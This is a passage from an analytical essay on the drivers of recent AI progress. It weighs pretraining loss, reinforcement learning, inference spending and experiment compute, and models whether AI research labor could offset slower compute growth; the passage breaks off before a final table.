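OpenAI's data are evidence against the simplest explanation for 2024 and 2025, that developers began training much larger models. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist published the pretraining loss, expressed as log-perplexity, of 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare this number and use it in shared safety standards.

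To calculate log-perplexity, OpenAI gives a model a passage of text and records the probability the model assigns to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the example of a model that has read "I really like" and must predict "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the recorded probabilities, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would score 0.99, and at 47% it would score 0.76.

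Those two scores are near opposite ends of OpenAI's published range. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Later models scored below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Most of the fall in log-perplexity after GPT-4 happened in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with 2.7 years at the old rate.

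OpenAI's models improved little at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. During the same period, however, METR's time horizon estimates for OpenAI models rose about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, was the exception.

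Pretraining methods can improve while the loss stays flat. A developer with a more efficient method can train a better model at the same cost, or an equally good one more cheaply. The second choice leaves the loss unchanged, but a cheaper model makes reinforcement learning and long agent runs more affordable. OpenAI may have used much of its pretraining progress to make models cheaper.

### What happened to the loss in 2026?

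The faster fall since February 2026 could come from larger training runs, better methods or better data. As Raschka points out, OpenAI's chart doesn't show training FLOP, so it can't be used to separate these causes. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although GPT-5.5 is more than a year newer. If OpenAI published the pretraining compute for each, the ratio would directly measure progress in its pretraining methods.

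The time horizon may also have grown faster because developers went back to models they had already trained and gave them more pretraining. Vladimir Nesov suggested this for both OpenAI and Anthropic in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He also guessed that new pretraining methods in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute. These are an outsider's inferences from the published curves.

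The sharp bend could also be partly an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord raised this concern, and that OpenAI acknowledges it tested the models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some improvement in 2024 and make the earlier part of the curve look too flat, but it would not explain a drop that began two years later.

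The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and newer models train on more code than older ones did, so they might have improved at code without improving as much at other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found some evidence against this: open models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text written after their training data ended were strongly correlated. OpenAI's models could still have the problem, because their training data may have shifted further towards code.

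If the improvement in pretraining is real, it is probably lengthening time horizons now. But it began well after horizon growth sped up, so there seem to have been two separate changes since 2024, first large gains from post-training and then faster progress in pretraining.

### A new method and a new way to spend compute

Reinforcement learning is the leading explanation for the first change. Suppose a model can solve a programming problem on one attempt in ten. The developer has it make 64 attempts, runs a program that checks each answer, and adjusts the model towards whatever it did in the six or so that passed. Because the model learns from its own work, the developer needs problems with checkable answers but doesn't need worked solutions. Attempts can last for many steps, so the model can practice the planning, testing and correcting of mistakes that long tasks require.

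Reinforcement learning counts as algorithmic progress because a developer can add a modest amount of it to an existing model and get abilities that would take much more compute to reach by pretraining alone. But each attempt the model makes at a training problem also uses compute. Once the method works, the developer can use more compute to get further gains, through more problems, more attempts and longer tasks, just as it can with a larger pretraining run.

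A hypothetical example shows why this could speed up progress temporarily. A developer's training compute grows fivefold every year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% over the first two years.

| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
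| 1 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50-fold |
| 2 | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 | 25-fold |
| 3 | 12,500 | 50% | 6,250 | 5-fold |

For two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows much faster than total compute. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds a similar amount of ability, progress will be unusually fast until reinforcement learning's share of the total stops rising. After that, its compute can grow only as fast as total compute.

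Whitfill and colleagues count only total training compute when they divide growth between compute and algorithms. That total grows fivefold every year in the example, so their method would credit the extra progress in the first two years to better algorithms. Researchers had to invent the technique, but part of the gain came from moving compute to where it was more useful, and a developer can't keep doing that indefinitely.

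In early 2026, some forecasters expected horizon growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. There was no clear slowdown as of November 2026. METR's newest doubling time is still about half the old one, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is well above the old trend.

That is evidence against an early slowdown, but not against the reasoning behind the forecast. The forecast also covers 2027, and developers rarely disclose how they divide their training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning's share has stopped rising. Pretraining also began to improve faster in February 2026, so its gains could have replaced fading gains from reinforcement learning without visibly changing the overall trend.

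### How much came from outside pretraining?

Ivanov estimated the split for open models using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model before any later training). If a newer model scores higher than an older one with the same base-model loss, something other than pretraining loss must explain the difference.

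With loss held fixed, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of the progress came from outside pretraining (interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

The sample starts after reasoning models had arrived, so it excludes the initial jump that Epoch found. Extending it back to 2023 would probably raise the share from outside pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, whose developers have far more compute to spend on reinforcement learning. The share from outside pretraining also combines the effects of more compute for reinforcement learning, better ways of using it, longer reasoning and copying from stronger models.

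Another clue is which tasks models improved on most. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply when a program can check the answer, and harder when success is a matter of judgment or takes months to confirm. METR's November update included some of these harder-to-check tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the new tests of AI ability that AI models designed to be useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

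This pattern fits reinforcement learning better than pretraining, which should improve a wider range of skills. However, results from a single date don't show how fast each skill has improved, and models may always have been weaker at judgment. Measuring performance on the same judgment tasks over several years would be a better test, and Naam's figures from inside OpenAI come closest to that so far.

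### Longer reasoning at a higher price

Reasoning models also use more inference compute because they write out long intermediate steps before answering or acting. Some of the growth in horizons could therefore come from developers spending more on each task. If that were the main cause, progress would slow once running an agent cost as much as hiring a person.

The cost of running an agent can rise in proportion to task length without making the agent more expensive relative to a person. Suppose an agent spends $5 on a one-hour task and later becomes able to do an eight-hour task. If the longer task costs $40, the agent still costs $5 per hour of human work. If it costs $400, the price is $50 per hour, and another tenfold increase would bring it to $500, more than most programmers charge. It is therefore useful to check whether inference costs double faster than the time horizon does, as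 a reader proposed in response to Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, used the cost of running agents on METR's tasks to argue that most recent progress did not depend on this kind of spending. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that most successful runs had low costs. Inference compute could still have contributed a lot, provided the costs remained affordable.

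The effects of inference compute and reinforcement learning are hard to separate. An agent that can't notice its mistakes gains little from more inference compute, and reinforcement learning teaches it to use the extra steps. Epoch AI says its own results have the same problem, because more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so a curve plotted against release date can't show which mattered most.

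### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic provided stronger evidence for better methods as the explanation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN notes that many used considerably less. A clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

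"Most" allows for important exceptions. Nesov argued that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less, and possibly Opus 5.0 as well. Anthropic hasn't published a list of which models are above or below that level.

Opus 4.6 came out seven months after Grok 4 and had a horizon of 12 hours, compared with METR's estimate of 109 minutes for Grok 4. If Nesov is right, Opus 4.6 used less than a fifth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4. With a horizon elasticity of 0.454, multiplying the horizon by 6.6 takes about 64 times as much effective compute. To do that with a fifth of the actual compute, Opus 4.6's methods would have to be about 320 times as efficient as Grok 4's. Using the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, 5.3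 hours, the factor is about 50.

The comparison is between two companies, and Anthropic may already have had much better methods when xAI trained Grok 4, so the result doesn't show 50-fold progress in seven months. METR also measured the two models with different task sets. But the size of the result suggests that total training compute poorly predicts the horizons of recent models, or that the elasticity estimated from Llama and Qwen doesn't apply to them.

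The 10^26 figure may also leave out compute that contributed to the result. Nesov guessed that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5. If so, a small training run would have benefited from an earlier, much larger one. Kaplan's statement also doesn't cover compute used for experiments, and he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Algorithmic progress may also be faster because AI systems now do some of the research behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this possibility.

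### The new doubling time in the old equation

A 3.6-month doubling time corresponds to a logarithmic growth rate of 2.31 a year, nearly twice the old rate of 1.19. In the equation based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, the horizon's growth rate equals the elasticity times the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency. The old values were 0.454 for the elasticity and growth rates of 1.35 for compute and 1.265 for algorithmic efficiency. At least one of these values must have changed to produce the new rate.

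If only algorithmic progress changed, then

2.31 = 0.454 × (1.35 + 3.74)

A rate of 3.74 means efficiency improved about 42-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold before. If compute and algorithms both kept growing at their old rates, the elasticity would have to be 2.31 / 2.615, or about 0.88. The table includes these cases and two others.

| What changed | Compute growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Horizon elasticity | Compute's share of growth |
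|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the seven-month trend) | 3.9-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.454 | 52% |
| Only algorithms | 3.9-fold | 42-fold | 0.454 | 27% |
| Only the elasticity | 3.9-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.88 | 52% |
| Algorithms and the elasticity | 3.9-fold | 10-fold | 0.63 | 37% |
| Only compute | 46-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.454 | 75% |

The scenario in the last row is the easiest to rule out. Nothing in the data on chips, spending or electrical capacity suggests that training compute grew 46-fold a year, and Anthropic's disclosure is evidence against it.

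A 42-fold gain from algorithms alone is possible but extreme. It is just above 37-fold, the upper end of Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval, and near the top of Anson Ho's 2- to 50-fold range for the efficiency of all training. It would be more plausible if much of it came from the one-time introduction of reinforcement learning, but then it would be a mistake to project the same rate far into the future.

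A higher elasticity also has a plausible cause. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the elasticity from models released in 2024, before developers used much reinforcement learning to train agents. A better base model may lengthen the horizon more if the model can notice and repair its own mistakes than if it fails at the first error. With an elasticity of 0.88, doubling effective compute would lengthen the horizon by 84% instead of 37%. But no one has measured the elasticity for recent models, and 0.88 is only the value needed to explain the faster growth if the other rates stay fixed.

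The fourth row seems the most plausible of the five because it uses Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency and needs only a moderate rise in elasticity. The equation leaves out inference compute, so any horizon growth that came from longer reasoning would reduce the changes needed in efficiency growth and elasticity.

The older equation can still divide up growth, since some set of values will always fit. It forecast badly because forecasting requires those values to stay constant, and they changed. It also treats a FLOP of pretraining and a FLOP of reinforcement learning as interchangeable, which was a reasonable simplification when nearly all training compute went to pretraining.

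If a compute shortage left a model with 1% less training compute and algorithms stayed the same, its horizon would be about 0.45% shorter in the second row and 0.88% shorter in the third. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to train several models with one 2026 recipe but different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning, then measure how long a task each could finish. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves, but a curve of loss against date can't replace that experiment.

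## Would algorithmic progress slow if compute did?

Algorithmic progress depends on compute in at least two ways. Researchers need compute for experiments that test which ideas work, and some ideas save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If these links are strong, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. The equation for time horizon growth omits this effect because it adds growth in compute to growth in algorithmic efficiency as if each could change without the other.

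### Most development compute goes to experiments

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute, and only a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI based the total on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was spread over several years, so Epoch interpreted it as $2 billion of spending in 2024.

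The largest final training run was for GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million, and OpenAI's other models from the period added roughly $100 million. Even at the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. The rest of the money paid for test runs, AI-written training data and models that OpenAI never released.

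Smaller companies divide their spending in a similar way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock market filings of two Chinese developers and found that final runs took 12% of development spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

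A developer can also quickly change how it splits compute between final training runs and other development work. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's development spending was on course to reach $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A developer short of compute could therefore protect its largest training runs for a while by cutting other work. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, cutting all other development work by 11% would have paid for twice as much final training, but the company would have tested fewer ideas for its next models.

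### The law of idea production

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) introduced economists' standard model of how research effort becomes progress. Earlier models implied that a larger research effort would permanently raise an economy's growth rate, but data from industrialized countries contradicted this. In Jones's model, ideas can get harder to find, so steady progress requires a research effort that keeps growing.

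Whitfill and colleagues applied this law to AI, with experiment compute as the only research input:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of increase, E is experiment compute and θ is a constant. With 1% more experiment compute, progress speeds up by λ percent. The exponent λ is below 1 if experiments run at the same time partly duplicate each other. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed amount of experiment compute would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as A rises, because researchers have already used the easier ideas.

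Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g:

g = θ × E^λ / A^β

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the bottom grows at β × g. Setting these equal gives the steady state:

g = (λ / β) × growth rate of experiment compute

If efficiency improves faster than this steady rate, A^β grows faster than E^λ and g falls. If it improves more slowly, g rises. In both cases g moves back toward the steady rate, which is proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. Halving that growth rate therefore eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

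Most of the adjustment could happen within two years. Suppose λ is 1, experiment compute has been growing 3.7-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of 1.3) and efficiency has been tripling each year (a rate of 1.1). If the logarithmic growth rate of compute suddenly halves to 0.65, or 1.9-fold a year, the growth rate of efficiency falls to 0.74 after one year and 0.64 after two, and eventually approaches 0.55. With a smaller λ, the adjustment would take longer.

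Research also needs people to think of ideas and write the code that tests them. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight of about two-thirds in research and people the rest. They reason that competing companies spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, and guess that 59% to 75% of research spending goes to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which compute has a weight of 45%.

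The table applies these weights to Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI since late 2022, which are 3.7-fold a year for compute and 2.3-fold a year for staff. In every row, λ / β is set so that efficiency triples each year before the slowdown, and staff keeps growing at the same rate afterward.

| Weight of compute in research | Yearly efficiency gain if compute growth halves | Yearly efficiency gain if compute stops growing |
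|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7-fold | Falls towards none |
| 67% | 2.0-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 45% | 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0% | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |

A company that can't afford more chips may not keep doubling its staff either. If staff growth also halved, the gain in the middle column would be 1.7-fold in every row.

The choice of weights matters less for time horizons, because a slowdown in compute growth affects training compute directly, whatever happens to research. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would lower the horizon's growth rate by about 45%, rather than 50%, if researchers were included with a two-thirds weight. Giving that weight to compute instead, as Ho and Whitfill do, makes the drop about 47%.

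All these figures assume the law holds for AI, and the evidence for that is thin. Economists developed it for economies where research inputs grow by a few percent a year, not several-fold. The estimates also count only work inside the labs, although the labs use ideas from universities. Ho and Whitfill propose testing the role of compute directly by giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing what they invent.

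### Substituting researchers for compute

If a lab hires more researchers but gets no more chips, the new researchers might design better experiments, or they might only have to wait for compute to run them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another using the elasticity of substitution, which is unrelated to the horizon elasticity. Here, it is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress.

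Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 with one model and −0.10 with another. Suppose wages doubled relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, a company would use six times as much compute per researcher, while with an elasticity of zero it wouldn't change the ratio at all. (A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

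The models give different results because they define the research input differently. The model that gives 2.58 measures it in operations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of research spending rose. This is what we would expect if compute could readily replace researchers' work.

The model that gives −0.10 counts near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the company's main training runs. These became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. For example, if the price of an operation halves while the main training run grows tenfold, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without them.

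The data are too poor to choose between the models. Companies don't publish their research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect they wanted to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation that gives −0.10, so the equation's close fit (an R² of 0.982) is partly automatic.

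Taken literally, the near-frontier model also predicts that a compute slowdown would cause no loss of algorithmic progress. If training runs and experiment compute both grow more slowly, a lab can still run the same number of experiments at the size of its main runs. This is surprising because researchers are a poorer substitute for experiments in this model than in the other one.

### How large do the experiments have to be?

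In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute limits AI research less than estimates from other industries suggest. One such estimate, for US manufacturing, puts the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. But most of these estimates measure short-run responses, before producers have had time to reorganize. AI researchers can also stop unpromising tests early or extrapolate from smaller models, which a washing machine factory can't do. And they can improve some things, such as the software that connects a model to its tools, without many large experiments.

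Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. When efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. In the law of idea production, this means replacing E with A × E, and the steady state becomes

g = λ / (β − λ) × growth rate of experiment compute

as long as β is larger than λ. Progress is still proportional to compute growth, so this feedback alone wouldn't protect a lab from a slowdown.

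Davidson's historical argument is more relevant to a slowdown. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so that supply could support fewer near-frontier experiments over time. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to identify methods that work at scale. The measured rates of algorithmic progress are also too uncertain to rule out a moderate slowdown. OpenAI's experiments also became larger relative to its final runs in 2025, a year of fast progress.

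*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives more direct evidence on the size of experiments. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, where possible, adds up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could repeat them in a day and a half.

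A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Testing them may still take a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, for example, a method for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s to test.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. Limiting researchers to eight H100s, or to the total operations used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of them. Those still possible include the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the efficiency gain up to 2023. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

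This catalog probably understates how much compute a modern lab needs. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, and often leave out later tests of whether a method still works in a large model. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small tests and failed in large ones. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly, so some could have made the same discoveries with less compute.

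The compute used for each innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The largest training runs grew faster, at about fivefold a year, so experiments have become smaller relative to them, which supports Davidson's historical argument. But if new ideas require 2.5 times as much compute every year, a lab whose compute only doubles each year would be able to test fewer of them. The growth could instead reflect the hardware researchers had, since those with more of it used more operations.

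### Ideas that pay off only at scale

An idea that researchers can discover with little compute may still need a large training run to produce gains. Forethought calculates from the results of Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling every seven months, as training compute grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so a lab that had already switched would have gained far less.

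Davidson thinks the effect is much smaller when a lab compares its new methods with last year's rather than with an LSTM. In his hypothetical example, a year's gain falls from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold if compute stays at last year's level, which removes 24% of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halved instead of stopping, the loss would be about 12%, assuming the gain rises smoothly with compute.

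Compute growth can add little to an algorithm's value in one year but a lot over many years. Davidson also imagines a mixture-of-experts design that gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. If the increase is spread evenly over that range, the design's value rises by only 13% in a year when compute triples. But a developer stuck at 10^20 FLOP would miss nearly all of the eventual benefit. Comparing each model with last year's best method hides this loss, because it attributes the older method's growing advantage to compute.

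Josephson argues that algorithmic progress depends on compute strongly enough to make fast progress without more compute unlikely. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025), a paper from his team, separates advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. In a model with 165 million parameters, three advances that help at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Josephson estimates that the Transformer gives a gain of 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale, and attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to advances that need large scale. One of his examples is multi-query attention, a memory-saving method from 2019 that seemed to offer little in the small models of the time but was later used in several large ones.

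The experiments in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* don't test this claim well. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy pointed out that multi-query attention was the only tested method that the team had classed as needing scale. The team measured its effect on training loss, but its purpose is to make a finished model cheaper to run. The Transformer is also a poor example of an idea that researchers can't find without large-scale compute. Its inventors needed eight chips, and Gundlach and colleagues measured an almost eightfold advantage over LSTMs even in small models.

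Reinforcement learning is a better example, because it works only if some of the model's attempts succeed. If a weak model succeeds on one attempt in 10,000, it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts, so it would learn almost nothing. A lab that had never trained anything larger than GPT-2 might have tried the method and given up. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent but knows of no conclusive measurement.

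Slower compute growth would delay methods that become useful only at larger scale, even if someone had already thought of them. Suppose a method needs ten times today's training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers reach that level in 1.4 years. If it grows about 2.2-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, they need 2.9 years. Improvements in data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI suggests that developers might make rapid progress by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, though nobody knows how far that could go.

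### Chinese developers with fewer chips

Chinese developers are an imperfect natural experiment in doing AI research with less compute. OpenAI's $5 billion development budget for 2024 was 23 times what Z.ai spent in a 12-month period ending in mid-2025, and 35 times what MiniMax spent in the year to September 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. DeepSeek still came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute. If algorithmic progress required experiments on OpenAI's scale, we would expect Chinese companies to keep falling further behind.

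DeepSeek's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.8 million chip-hours for its final run, compared with 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek saved compute with a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, five came from DeepSeek itself, although that count may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek's record is the best evidence that a lab with restricted access to chips can invent methods as well as copy them. But Josephson notes that the most valuable of DeepSeek's methods work best at large scale, so DeepSeek's results don't show what a lab could achieve with much smaller training runs.

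The main confounder is distillation from US models. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A company that trains on such exchanges benefits from Anthropic's compute and experiments without paying for them. Followers also learn from published papers and rumors, and can focus their research on what others have already shown to be possible. Their progress therefore shows that staying close behind the leaders takes little compute, but it doesn't show that the leaders could keep advancing with as little. If compute slowed everywhere, the followers would have fewer new methods to copy.

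If copying replaced most experiments, followers should spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this. MiniMax spent 23% on final runs, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai spent only 12%, and MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models. Even companies well behind the frontier seem to need a lot of compute beyond their final runs.

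Barnett and Josephson draw opposite conclusions about US export controls. Barnett thinks rival countries already have enough chips for current algorithmic research, while Josephson expects the controls to slow the discovery of the most valuable methods. Moonshot reportedly expects that its major releases would take twice as long without rented foreign chips, which fits Josephson's view better. But losing those chips would reduce Moonshot's training compute as well as its experiment compute, so longer gaps between releases wouldn't necessarily mean its research had slowed as much.

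## Can AI researchers make up for missing compute?

A lab that is short of compute can hire more people, but OpenAI's staff has grown only about 2.3-fold a year. AI systems could add research labor much faster, because a lab can start thousands of copies of an agent as soon as it has chips to run them. If these agents found better algorithms quickly enough, the gains might make up for the missing compute.

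### More labor, better experiments and faster code

How much extra labor a lab would need depends on how research combines labor and chips. Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula:

pace of research ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

A lab that lost half its experiment compute would do research 27% more slowly and would need 1.8 times as much labor to return to its old pace. If it lost 90%, it would need 6.6 times as much labor. Few labs could hire that many skilled people, but AI agents might do the work instead.

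AI researchers could also save compute by choosing experiments better. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 tests a month and one in 20 of the ideas it tests works, so it finds five improvements. If AI researchers screened the ideas well enough that one in ten of those tested worked, the lab would find the same five improvements with 50 tests.

Some research saves compute directly. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the best speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's real training runs have much less room for improvement, because engineers have already tuned that code. If a run achieves 30% of its chips' peak speed, better code could do the same arithmetic at most 3.3 times as fast.

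But AI researchers need chips too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 480 H100s around the clock. The agents probably use fewer chips than that, because list prices for AI models cover more than the cost of chips.

Until algorithms improve, full automation makes research more dependent on compute, because AI agents, unlike human researchers, compete with experiments for chips. In Greenblatt's formula, a lab whose labor came entirely from AI would do best to give 55% of its research compute to agents and 45% to experiments. Halving its chips would halve both inputs and cut the pace of research by 50%, compared with 27% if its researchers were human.

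### Will the gains outrun the difficulty?

When AI agents improve algorithms, the same chips can run more agents, or more capable ones, which may find the next improvement sooner. If this makes progress accelerate while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which works against the acceleration.

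Economists' models summarize this contest in one number, r, which Davidson says researchers commonly estimate as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the law of idea production, r is λ / β, which in steady state equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is 2, each doubling of research inputs eventually doubles efficiency twice.

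Suppose chips are fixed, AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles research effort. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one. The lab also has twice as much effort available, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the previous one. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Effort needed, relative to the previous doubling | Months for each of the first four doublings | Time for five doublings |
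|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 31 years |

When r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and progress accelerates. With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so some limit missing from the formula would have to stop the process. When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

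The threshold for r is 1 only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. If experiments need chips that the lab can't add, doubling AI labor less than doubles research effort. With Greenblatt's weight of 55% for labor, research effort rises 1.46-fold, and r has to exceed 1 / 0.55, or 1.8, for progress to accelerate. With the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill prefer, r has to exceed 3. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, but an r estimated from historical data already includes this effect. The threshold would be lower if better algorithms made each agent smarter as well as reducing the compute it needs.

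The historical data put r so close to the threshold that whether it falls above or below depends on the choice of weights. The next table uses OpenAI's growth since late 2022 (3.7-fold a year in compute and 2.3-fold in staff) and Anson Ho's best guess that efficiency rises tenfold a year.

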